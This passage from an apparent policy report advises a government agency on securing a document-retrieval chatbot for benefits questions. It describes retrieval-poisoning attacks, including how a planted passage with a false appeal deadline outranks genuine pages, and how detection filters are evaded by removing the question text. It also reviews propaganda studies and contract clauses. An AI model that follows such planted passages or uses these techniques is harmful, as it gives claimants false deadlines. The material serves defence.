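*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the first study of attacks on this process, set out two conditions for a planted passage. It must score high enough for the software to retrieve it, and it must then sway the model's answer. These aims can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question would rank very high but contain nothing to change the answer. The attack therefore joins two pieces of text, one for each condition. An attacker who knows nothing about the retrieval software can open with the target question and follow it with a plausible false statement.

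Suppose people have 30 days to appeal a benefit decision, and an attacker wants the chatbot to tell them they have 90. The chatbot retrieves five passages. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits for appeals | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |
| How to appeal | 0.83 | 2 | 2 |
| Planted: "How long do I have to appeal? You have 90 days." | 0.81 | – | 3 |
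| Late appeals | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |
| Appeal forms | 0.76 | 4 | 5 |
| Understanding your decision letter | 0.74 | 5 | Not retrieved |

The planted passage only has to score above 0.74, the fifth passage's score, to replace it, even if the correct page still ranks higher. The model then receives four genuine passages and one false one. If only the page on time limits mentions the 30 days, the model has one statement supporting that limit and one contradicting it.

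Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts. On one standard set of questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The size of the store gave little protection because a planted passage competes only with the few passages closest to the same question. But the test favoured the attacker. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that the software retrieved five passages, so the planted ones could fill the whole context and leave the model nothing to compare them with.

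### Attacks with a single passage

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one planted passage per question. The passage says that many sources giving the correct answer are outdated and that the latest data confirms the attacker's answer. This is hard for a government chatbot to resist because rules do change, and genuine pages announce the changes in much the same words.

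Korn tested this attack on four systems built around the same model, GPT-5-mini, using 921 factual questions and a store of Wikipedia passages. For comparison, Korn also planted an ordinary false passage that was not written to rank well or discredit other sources. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on questions the system had answered correctly before the attack.

| How the system works | Ordinary false passage | CorruptRAG passage |
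|---|---|---|
| Searches once, then answers from ten passages | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Lets the model decide whether to search again | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model, then has the copies debate | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Has the model write code to sift through about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

In the single-search system, the software retrieved the ordinary false passage for about 61.5% of questions. When it did, the model gave the false answer 49.3% of the time, or for about 30% of all questions. The CorruptRAG passage opened with the question, so the software retrieved it almost every time, but most of its advantage over the ordinary passage came from its claim that other sources were out of date.

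Letting the model search again looks worthwhile, since the first two systems were both about 92% accurate with no attack. The debating system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without planted text, though Korn's version differed from the original design. The system that read 2,600 passages resisted best, perhaps only because one false passage among so many has little influence. GPT-5-mini is a small model and stronger ones may be harder to fool, so the systems' ranking is more useful to an agency than the exact rates.

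Laboratory tests may also generally overstate how often attacks succeed. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and 7 defences. Attacks that worked well on five standard sets of questions were much less effective on expanded versions of those sets. More elaborate retrieval systems, including ones that search in several stages, were still vulnerable.

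### Why filters test better than they work

Many proposed defences screen the retrieved passages before the model reads them, and their developers often report near-perfect detection. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations of defences and found that these results depend heavily on how the researchers made the poisoned passages. In at least 8 evaluations, the passages contained the target question word for word. In another 5, they were of unusual length or repeated the same text. A filter can score well in these tests by spotting such quirks, which a real attacker can leave out.

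To measure the effect, Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's passages. The software still retrieved 93% of them, and the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Kumar and Sahaym had reconstructed RAGuard themselves, so the original might do somewhat better. They also designed a filter of their own, but an attacker who knew how it worked got 97.7% of planted documents past it.

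Filters also remove genuine passages, and 12 of the 21 evaluations don't report how often this happens at the setting the filter would use in practice. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, RAGuard removed 9.8% of genuine passages, and a filter that looks for contradictions between passages removed 42.0%. At the 9.8% rate, if errors are independent, a chatbot that retrieves five genuine passages per question would lose at least one of them for about 40% of questions. Question-and-answer pages on government sites often contain the user's question word for word, and a filter that treats this as a sign of poisoning would block some of the most useful pages in the store.

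An agency therefore gains more by controlling who can write to the store than by trying to recognise poison once it is inside.

### Own pages, approved sites or the open web

If a chatbot answers only from the agency's own published pages, an attacker needs a staff account, a cooperative insider or a careless editor to plant text in its sources. The agency can also correct any mistake itself. GOV.UK Chat takes a similar approach, answering only from official pages. The drawback is that the agency's pages won't cover everything users need. Someone appealing a benefit decision may need to know about court fees, which another body sets, and the chatbot should then say that it doesn't know. The agency should limit the sources to published guidance rather than include everything on its servers. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists internal wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties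 among the places where an attacker might insert text.

A list of approved sites fills many of these gaps. The agency doesn't control what those sites publish, so the list should name particular sections of each site. A court's official website, for example, might hold reliable fee tables alongside documents that the public has uploaded. Staff also need to recheck the list, since an organisation can let its web address lapse and anyone can then buy it. Copying approved pages into the agency's own store lets staff review changes before the chatbot uses them, though this causes some delay.

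The open web offers the widest coverage and the most recent information, but anyone can add to it. One technology reporter published a page ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating journalists, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not, according to Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*.

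A larger experiment shows that AI search services don't always cite planted posts. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers invented ten harmless topics and published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN. They then asked ten AI search services three questions per topic every day for a week, collecting 2,100 answers. For one topic, an invented smart-home device, 47 of 210 answers (22.4%) cited the posts, all from three of the ten services. DeepSeek never cited a post on any topic. The researchers had made the task easy by choosing topics nobody else had written about.

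### State propaganda in chatbot answers

The most extensive evidence on chatbots that search the web comes from studies of state propaganda, and their results seem to conflict.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The answers were generally factual but rarely included a source's links to a state.

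The Global Disinformation Index reported a much higher figure in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated the claim. For example, Russia had not captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, but when asked eight times whether it had, Mistral sometimes answered that there was no evidence of a capture and sometimes stated the capture as fact.

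The largest audit found much less propaganda. Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers for a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which they describe in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* They used software to generate the questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. Even on questions about the propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

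| Study | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election, in three languages | Citing a hostile-state source | 4.0% to 34.6% |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even to dispute it | 70% and 71% |

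### Why the rates differ

GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer went on to question the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Counting only answers that presented a claim as true would lower Claude's rate from 70% of all its answers to about 20% (0.70 × 0.28), and Mistral's rate would be about 34%.

Other studies use a different standard for a passing answer. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions about false stories to six chatbots. An answer passed only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers passed. Meta AI failed one question because it didn't warn that it couldn't confirm the claim until the sixth paragraph.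 Requiring the challenge at the start seems fair for a government chatbot, because its users may stop reading after the first sentence.

Studies that count citations measure how often chatbots cite propaganda sites, not how often they repeat false claims. An answer can cite a propaganda site to debunk it, and the NATO study found many citations in answers that were generally accurate. A headline such as Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) therefore doesn't mean that the chatbots told users anything false.

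The choice of questions matters at least as much as the scoring. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine, and almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. According to The Insider, the rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for openly manipulative ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, a preprint by Greene and Shapiro, likewise reports that problems were particularly rare on questions resembling ordinary searches.

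The high and low figures can therefore both be right. Suppose a chatbot states propaganda as fact in 20% of answers about thinly covered topics and 2% of other answers. If 5% of users' questions concern thinly covered topics, the overall rate is 2.9%. (The 2% and 5% are invented.) An agency can use the overall rate to estimate how often users will see propaganda stated as fact. The 20% is more relevant to a security test because it is closer to what an attacker could achieve by choosing the subject.

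Language also matters in some comparisons. In *When Chatbots Surface Russian State Media*, ISD asked its questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian and found little difference. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 for French and German, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap in Latvia was much larger, but it was between Russian and two other languages, probably because a search in Russian turns up far more Russian state media. The NATO researchers found a rate of 20.9% for Russian-language answers about Sweden's election, so Latvia's own media can explain only part of the difference.

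Asking in Chinese may have a similar effect. NewsGuard reports that when it asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the chatbot cited Russian state media for the claim that more than a third of the population had. In NPR's English-language test, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. These were different chatbots, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, an agency that serves people in several languages should test its chatbot in each one separately, because a good average could hide a bad result in Russian or Mandarin.

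### Deliberate planting or a lack of other coverage

Some researchers blame these failures on "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with false stories so that chatbots will pick them up. Others blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested the two explanations in April 2025 with 13 questions about false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked sites. Four chatbots gave 416 answers, of which 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions about details the mainstream press hadn't covered, and none came from questions about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. The researchers concluded that data voids were the more likely cause. They criticised an earlier NewsGuard report, which had found false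 claims in 33% of answers, for relying on obscure questions and counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as false.

The NATO study partly supports this conclusion. Only 1% of the hostile-state citations went to the Pravda network, and most of the rest went to open state media and institutions. The rate didn't rise before the election, as it probably would have if someone had been planting stories to influence the vote. A simpler cause may be access. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that leading newspapers usually sit behind paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free to read.

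But in the NATO study, data voids explain the chatbots' false answers better than their questionable citations. The chatbots cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented topics, where better sources were available, though their answers on those topics were mostly accurate.

The two causes also overlap. Someone who invents an event creates a data void, because no newspaper reports that a village has not fallen. A criminal could do the same by inventing a winter heating grant. No official page would mention the grant, so a chatbot that searched the open web might find only the criminal's page, which would have a form for bank details. The agency can fill the void by publishing a warning, but only after it hears about the scam. A chatbot limited to official pages would find no such grant and could tell the user so.

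Blocking known bad sites is a weaker fix than allowing only approved ones. GDI tested Claude with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but false claims can still reach a chatbot through sites that nobody has listed yet. An approved list excludes every site until someone has checked it.

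The agency's own pages are the best starting point for questions about entitlements, deadlines and payments. Approved pages from other official bodies can fill gaps that show up in users' questions. Searching the open web is hard to justify for these subjects, because the agency already has the correct answer to most of the questions and a search adds little except a greater risk of error.

### Who may publish to the store

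The safety of a closed store depends on how documents are added to it. The simplest rule is that the store may contain only pages that have gone through the agency's normal publishing process. Staff shouldn't be able to add files directly, and files uploaded by the public should never enter the store, even if the chatbot reads them during a conversation. Comments and consultation responses should also be kept out, even though they appear on the agency's website.

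The agency should give each editor rights only over the subjects they handle, so an attacker who steals a parking department employee's password can't rewrite the rules on disability benefits. The account that copies pages from the website into the store needs particular care, because it can change everything at once. It should be able to read the website but not edit it, and no person should use it for daily work.

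### Reviewing changes

A second person should approve any change to an amount, a deadline, an eligibility rule, a phone number or a payment link. Software can find these changes by comparing the old and new versions of a page, so reviewers do not have to read every minor correction.

A planted passage can't affect an answer unless the software retrieves it, so the agency can also monitor which passages are retrieved. Staff can keep a list of a few hundred important questions and record which passages come up for each one. After every update, software reruns the questions and alerts staff to any passage that is new to the top five. In the appeals example, the planted passage would trigger an alert because it ranked third. This check doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so attackers can't evade it by deleting the question or padding the text. It misses attacks on questions that aren't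 on the list, so staff should add questions from the chatbot's logs.

An agency shouldn't rely on the model to detect contradictions between its sources. In Korn's single-search system, at most 7.5% of answers under the CorruptRAG attack were correct and pointed out the contradiction. The true figure was probably about half that, because the model that graded the answers overcounted such cases.

### Version history and rollback

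Honest mistakes can do the same damage as an attack. Korn used the ordinary false passage partly to represent outdated documents and conflicting versions of a policy, and it misled the single-search system on 30.7% of questions. An agency creates the same kind of false passage if it publishes this year's benefit rates and leaves last year's in the store.

Each passage in the store should therefore include the address of its source page, the version, the date it took effect and the name of the person who approved it. When a page changes, the software must delete all the passages made from the old version as well as add the new ones, because the old passages would still match the same questions. Old rates that people need for past claims can stay if every passage states which year it covers. The year has to be in the passage text because the heading that gives it may end up in a different passage.

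The agency should keep earlier versions of its sources outside the live store. If someone tampers with one page, staff can restore that page alone. When they don't know how far the tampering went, restoring the whole store to last week's copy is faster, but it also brings back the old version of every rule that changed during the week. Staff should practise and time both methods before launch, including how long the chatbot keeps giving saved answers to common questions.

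Rolling back the store corrects only future answers. To find out who already received a wrong answer, the agency needs a record of the passages the chatbot used for each answer, including their versions. If a false appeal deadline was live for three days, the agency can use that record to count how many people saw it. It can then contact users who were signed in, or publish a correction and accept late appeals from those who were anonymous.

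### Source links in answers

Links to sources let users check an answer, and they help staff trace a mistake to a particular page. The software should create these links from its own record of the retrieved passages. If the model writes the links itself, it may invent an address or copy one from a planted passage. Each link should lead to the relevant section and show when the agency last updated the page.

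A chatbot can link to a page that doesn't support its answer. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. An agency can test its chatbot by having staff compare a sample of answers with the linked pages, sentence by sentence. This will expose answers that depart from their sources, but it won't expose a false deadline on the official page itself unless someone who knows the rule reads the page.

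## Contract terms that limit leakage and tampering

An agency can correct its own pages at any time, but only through the contract can it influence the parts of a chatbot that a vendor runs. The contract can bar the vendor from training on the public's questions and require it to disclose information and allow tests. It can't change what a foundation model has already learned, and it doesn't bind outsiders who plant text on the web.

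US federal agencies base their contract terms on two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, and a standard clause from the General Services Administration (GSA).

### The budget office's memoranda

In memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), OMB told agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data, or on the system's answers, unless the agency explicitly consents. The ban protects people who tell a benefits chatbot about their debts, because an inference attack on the vendor's next model can't recover conversations that the model never trained on. It doesn't cover published guidance, which the vendor can collect from the web, and it has no effect on poisoned web pages.

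OMB also told agencies to avoid vendor lock-in, for example by securing the right to move their data to another supplier. Avoiding lock-in matters for security as well as price, because an agency that suspects a backdoor it can't remove has to be able to switch models.

Memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) implements a presidential order against ideological bias in the AI that the government buys. Agencies must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). A card, which is the developer's own summary of what it built, is a useful starting point for questions about training data, but the developer can't report poisoning it hasn't noticed.

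### The GSA clause and its status

GSA drafted clause 552.239-7001 for the government-wide contracts through which agencies buy much of their technology. It published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June. In the June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments and left open whether it would act by "deviation and/or formal rulemaking".

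By December 2026 the clause was in force, but GSA had not completed formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the final wording as a class deviation, which is a departure from its own buying regulation and serves as policy until GSA withdraws or codifies it. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. On 27 November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described formal rulemaking as yet to come.

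Officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to, so an agency that bought its model under one of the cheap deals of 2025 should check whether its contract contains these terms.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or for incidental uses | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
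| Suppliers behind the main contractor | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign models | Banned, along with foreign components | Contractors must make the most use they can of US-controlled models | Contractors need not pass origin rules down for fully open models or open-source components |
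| Contractor's liability for the cost of shutting a system down | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage that the officer fills in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The cap in the last row limits what an agency can recover if it ends the contract because the contractor broke the rules. GSA's 2025 deal priced Google's AI tools at $0.47 per agency, and 25% of an order at that price is about 12 cents. Both drafts also tied this liability to GSA's rules on ideological neutrality, not to leaks. An agency that wants compensation when a vendor trains on its data should negotiate a separate term for it.

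### What counts as government data

The definition in the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covers both the model's inputs and its outputs. Inputs include prompts, system prompts, documents and knowledge bases, and outputs include answers, metadata, logs and synthetic data. The definition excludes technical measurements, such as token counts and processing times, if they contain nothing about the government's use of the system.

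The definition fits a chatbot for civil servants better than one for the public. It covers what reaches the system "by or on behalf of the Government", but citizens type their questions on their own behalf. An agency could argue that its website submits those questions on the government's behalf, but it would be safer for the order to state that the public's questions and uploads are government data.

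Vendors wanted a narrower definition. At a GSA listening session in July, Megan Petersen of the Information Technology Industry Council asked the agency to exclude metadata and logs, according to Washington Technology's *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026). This would help vendors that study error rates, but logs also contain what people told the chatbot. If the definition excluded them, the training ban wouldn't cover the most sensitive material in the system.

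GSA's final wording excludes "technical system-level generated information", according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The wording also introduces the term "government usage context" for records created by the government's use of the model that reveal, alone or in combination, how the government works. A count of questions about an unannounced benefit might qualify even if no single question is secret. An agency should still specify that any log containing the text of a question is government data, because a vendor could call such a log technical information.

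### Limits on training, access and storage

Both drafts prohibited contractors from using government data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a language model, including one run by a third party. The ban is broader than OMB's, which covers only non-public data and publicly or commercially available AI. In June GSA also banned selling the data and passing it to companies outside the contract, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Without those additions, a vendor could have complied with the training ban while another company trained on the logs.

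The training ban keeps the agency's data out of the vendor's later models, where membership inference or extraction attacks could expose it. It doesn't stop attacks on the agency's own chatbot, which can still leak text from its context or from letters the agency used for fine-tuning.

An agency can't easily check whether the vendor obeys a ban on training on chatbot conversations. It could type made-up records like those in the memorisation test into its own chatbot and later test whether the vendor's new models reproduce them. If a model clearly reproduced one, that would be strong evidence of a breach. Finding none would mean little, because a model would probably not memorise a record it saw once among trillions of tokens.

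The March draft listed fine-tuning among the prohibited uses of government data, yet it also gave the government ownership of any model fine-tuned under the contract. An agency that wants a vendor to fine-tune a model should therefore authorise the work in writing, for one named dataset and one named model. The draft also required the contractor to reserve such a model for the government's exclusive use and treat it as confidential. These terms address attacks that need weights or token probabilities, which another customer with access to the model could otherwise run.

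Other terms deal with leaks that don't involve the model's parameters. In March GSA required contractors to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, which reduces the risk that one customer's chatbot retrieves another's documents. It also required "eyes off" handling, which means the vendor's staff may read the data only when they must, and each access is recorded. In June it added specific controls, including audit logs that track processing without capturing the data itself.

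Logs without content protect people from curious staff, but they don't help someone investigating an attack. An investigator has to read the questions, answers and passages to find out whether a user extracted a letter, or which planted passage produced a false deadline. The agency can solve this by keeping the full log under its own access rules and letting the vendor keep only the version without content.

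The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted vendors to be free to use inputs and outputs both to improve products and to prevent abuse. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) treats these uses as parts of one request, but an agency should separate them. A vendor can protect the agency by looking for repeated extraction attempts without training a general model on the conversations. Will reports that GSA's final clause allows security, support and hosting companies access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

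When the contract ends, the vendor must securely delete the government's data and custom models, including copies, backups and derivatives, and certify this in writing. Letson and colleagues list this among the terms that GSA kept in June. Deletion protects against later theft of the logs, but not against leaks from a model that the vendor trained in breach of the contract. "Derivatives" arguably covers such a model, but it would be better for an agency to name it explicitly.

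The contract may also not end for years, so an agency that wants the vendor to erase chat logs after 30 days has to set that period itself. It should make an exception for security incidents. Both drafts required contractors to preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days after an incident.

### Disclosure and trade secrets

Most of the disclosure terms in the March draft concern how the system runs. Within 30 days of winning the contract, the contractor had to name every AI system it used. Systems that retrieved documents had to show their sources, with direct links and the relevant excerpts, which helps staff trace retrieval poisoning.

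GSA asked for much less about training data. On request, a contractor had to supply documents on the system's logic, privacy controls, known biases and limitations. No item specifically addressed poisoning or the source of the pretraining text. The list ended with a catch-all for any other information the government needed to evaluate the system's risks. An agency could use it to ask how the developer filtered web comments or whether it scanned the finished model for backdoors. A vendor is more likely to answer if those questions are in the contract before it signs.

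In June GSA conceded that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the exemption as a direct response to industry concerns. Vendors have a fair case, because weights are a developer's main asset and every extra copy raises the risk of theft. But the better backdoor scans need the weights, and a vendor could also withhold its list of data sources by calling it a trade secret.

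The agency can ask the vendor, or an independent laboratory working on the vendor's premises, to run the scans and report the method, the types of trigger it looked for and the results. The agency still has to trust whoever runs the scans, but a vendor that makes a specific false statement in a contract takes a bigger legal risk than one that only calls its model "secure".

### Tests and notice of changes

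The most useful term against tampering is the government's right to test. GSA reserved the right to run automated assessments of the deployed system at any time with its own questions, and the March draft required contractors to provide the tools. The government doesn't have to show contractors the questions, so a vendor can't tune its model to pass them. This right could cover both the tests for planted records and the searches for backdoor triggers, since GSA may assess safety and "other factors determined by the Government".

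The March draft didn't mention token probabilities, which the planted-record tests require. An agency should explicitly request access to them, at least through a private testing interface.

Test results for one version of a model are weak evidence of how the next will behave. In March, GSA asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a new model before withdrawing the old one, for at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. Zava considers this the part of the clause most worth copying in private contracts, because notice of a model's withdrawal doesn't show the buyer whether its replacement works. During the overlap, staff responsible for a government chatbot can repeat the extraction tests and compare the two versions' answers about payments and deadlines.

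The contractor must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. In the March draft, the seven days started when the contractor identified the change, so the altered model might already have been answering the public for weeks. An agency should therefore rerun a short set of tests every day, whether or not it has received a notice.

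Commenters at the July session called the notice periods commercially impracticable, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The objection is reasonable for hosted models that change often, but an agency doesn't need every improvement right away. Keeping the same version until the agency has tested its replacement would solve most of the problem, though the contract should let the vendor repair urgent security flaws immediately.

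Both drafts required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, objected that GSA had borrowed a general definition of an incident and never described one specific to AI. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asks for separate criteria for language models, which the agency wants too. An agency could write its own criteria, under which an incident occurs when a user extracts personal data, someone finds planted text in the document store, or the developer learns that part of its training data was poisoned.

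### Developers outside the contract

A company that sells a chatbot to the government often configures a model that another company developed and perhaps a third runs. In March GSA made the main contractor responsible for all of these companies. In June it divided them into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and gave each group its own duties. The contractor could pass those duties down by contract or obtain a signed statement that a supplier had met them.

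Industry's main objection was that contractors can't impose terms on large developers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that GSA had placed its clause above all commercial terms, including the contractor's own agreements with model providers. A small contractor might then be liable because a developer refused to change its standard terms. BSA similarly wrote that contractors can't make requirements "flow up" to developers. For open-weight models there may be no agreement, since anyone can download the files. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

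GSA conceded much of this. It removed the four roles from the final clause, and contractors now pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Will quotes the chip maker Nvidia, which had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

That principle works well against leakage, because a company that never receives the public's questions can't train on them or lose them, but it works poorly against poisoning. The developer of an open-weight model chose and filtered the training data long before the agency signed a contract, and if a contractor runs the model on its own servers, the developer never handles government data. Under the final clause, the company that knows most about possible poisoning may therefore have no obligations to the agency. A promise from the contractor that the model is clean wouldn't help, since the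 contractor has no way of knowing.

If two models perform about equally well, an agency has reason to prefer the one whose developer will answer questions in writing about its data, even if the developer is not a party to the contract.

In the final clause, GSA kept the provision that overrides a vendor's terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking a button. The contractors' complaint about liability is reasonable, but without the override a vendor could cancel the training ban by updating the terms on its website. Defra's guidance on Gemini shows that the same company may use conversations under one set of terms and not under another.

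### Foreign models

The March draft prohibited any AI component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. In June GSA replaced the ban with a requirement to "maximize" the use of models from US companies that no foreign government can compel to disclose data. The June version still prohibited models controlled by governments that the US classes as adversaries, but it allowed incidental foreign components if they introduced no security risk.

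Such rules address two threats. A foreign government might order a company to hand over chat logs, which the company can do only if it receives them. It might also order the company to plant a backdoor, which could happen even when the agency runs the model on its own machines. GSA had the second threat in mind when it asked commenters about changes that "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions".

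BSA replied that nobody can reliably trace where a model comes from. Developers fine-tune one another's models, train small models on the output of large ones and release the results under new names, and the documentation often omits these steps. This is a strong objection to making contractors certify a model's full history, but a weaker reason to drop the rule altogether, as BSA wanted for open-source components, because a backdoor can survive further training and an agency benefits from knowing even part of that history.

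Under the final clause, contractors must pass the origin rules down for open-weight models but not for fully open models, whose code, weights and training data anyone can inspect. This distinction makes some sense for poisoning, since outsiders can at least search published training data for a suspicious phrase. But an attacker who posts poisoned comments on the web can reach American developers' datasets as easily as foreign ones.

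### The designation of Anthropic

The US government has also excluded a domestic supplier, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

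The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

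The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because a government can have a genuine security concern and still break the law by punishing a company for what it said. The majority's reasoning could apply to any chatbot supplier, since any vendor that trains and hosts a model can change its behaviour, and customers may not notice. If that power alone disqualified a supplier, an agency could not buy a hosted model from anyone. Excluding one company removes its influence but leaves the agency equally exposed to the next vendor, so the agency still needs fixed versions, notice of changes and its own tests.

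Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the March draft just after the government's public break with Anthropic. In that draft, GSA claimed the right to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred them from refusing tasks because of a vendor's discretionary policies. In June, GSA narrowed that right to the purposes of the contract but kept the ban on refusals.

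That ban could weaken a public chatbot's defences against extraction. A model's refusal to recite someone's address or continue a memorised letter may also come from the vendor's policy, and such refusals help make extraction take more attempts. An agency should require in its order that refusals protecting personal data and training data stay switched on.

The dispute also shows that an agency can lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to its own chatbot. GSA's March draft required vendors to let agencies export their conversations, uploaded documents and knowledge bases in open formats such as JSON. An agency could use these exports to rebuild its document store around another model, but it could not move a fine-tuned version of a closed model, because the vendor keeps the underlying model. The agency should therefore keep its own copies of the fine-tuning data and test questions, and try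 both on a second vendor's model before it has to switch.

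## Security authorisation and the control lists behind it

A US federal agency can't launch a chatbot until a senior official decides, after a security assessment, that the agency can accept the risk of running it. This authorisation covers the website, document store and logs as well as the model.

Agencies follow NIST's Risk Management Framework and choose their safeguards, or controls, from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. The catalogue applies to information systems in general, so staff have to work out what each control means for a language model.

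### From risk category to signature

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US research non-profit MITRE, lists the framework's seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor.

To prepare, the agency names the people responsible and decides how much risk it will tolerate. Staff then categorise the system by separately rating the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause. A low rating means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. The highest of the three ratings sets the category for the whole system.

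The US personnel office has launched a test chatbot that answers questions about public federal workforce data, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). A benefits chatbot may also use only public pages, but it could still leak sensitive information because its logs record users' debts and illnesses. If it gave a false appeal deadline, someone could lose their income. The benefits chatbot would therefore probably rate at least moderate for both confidentiality and integrity.

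The category determines the baseline, a standard set of controls. Staff adapt it by adding controls for particular threats, dropping those that don't apply and filling in details such as how often to run a scan. The system security plan records these choices. When the agency buys part of the system, many controls are what Kressel and colleagues call hybrid, meaning that the vendor carries out one part and the agency the other. The vendor might protect the model's weights while the agency decides who can edit the fine-tuning data. If the plan doesn't specify who does each part, the vendor and the agency may each assume that the other has done it.

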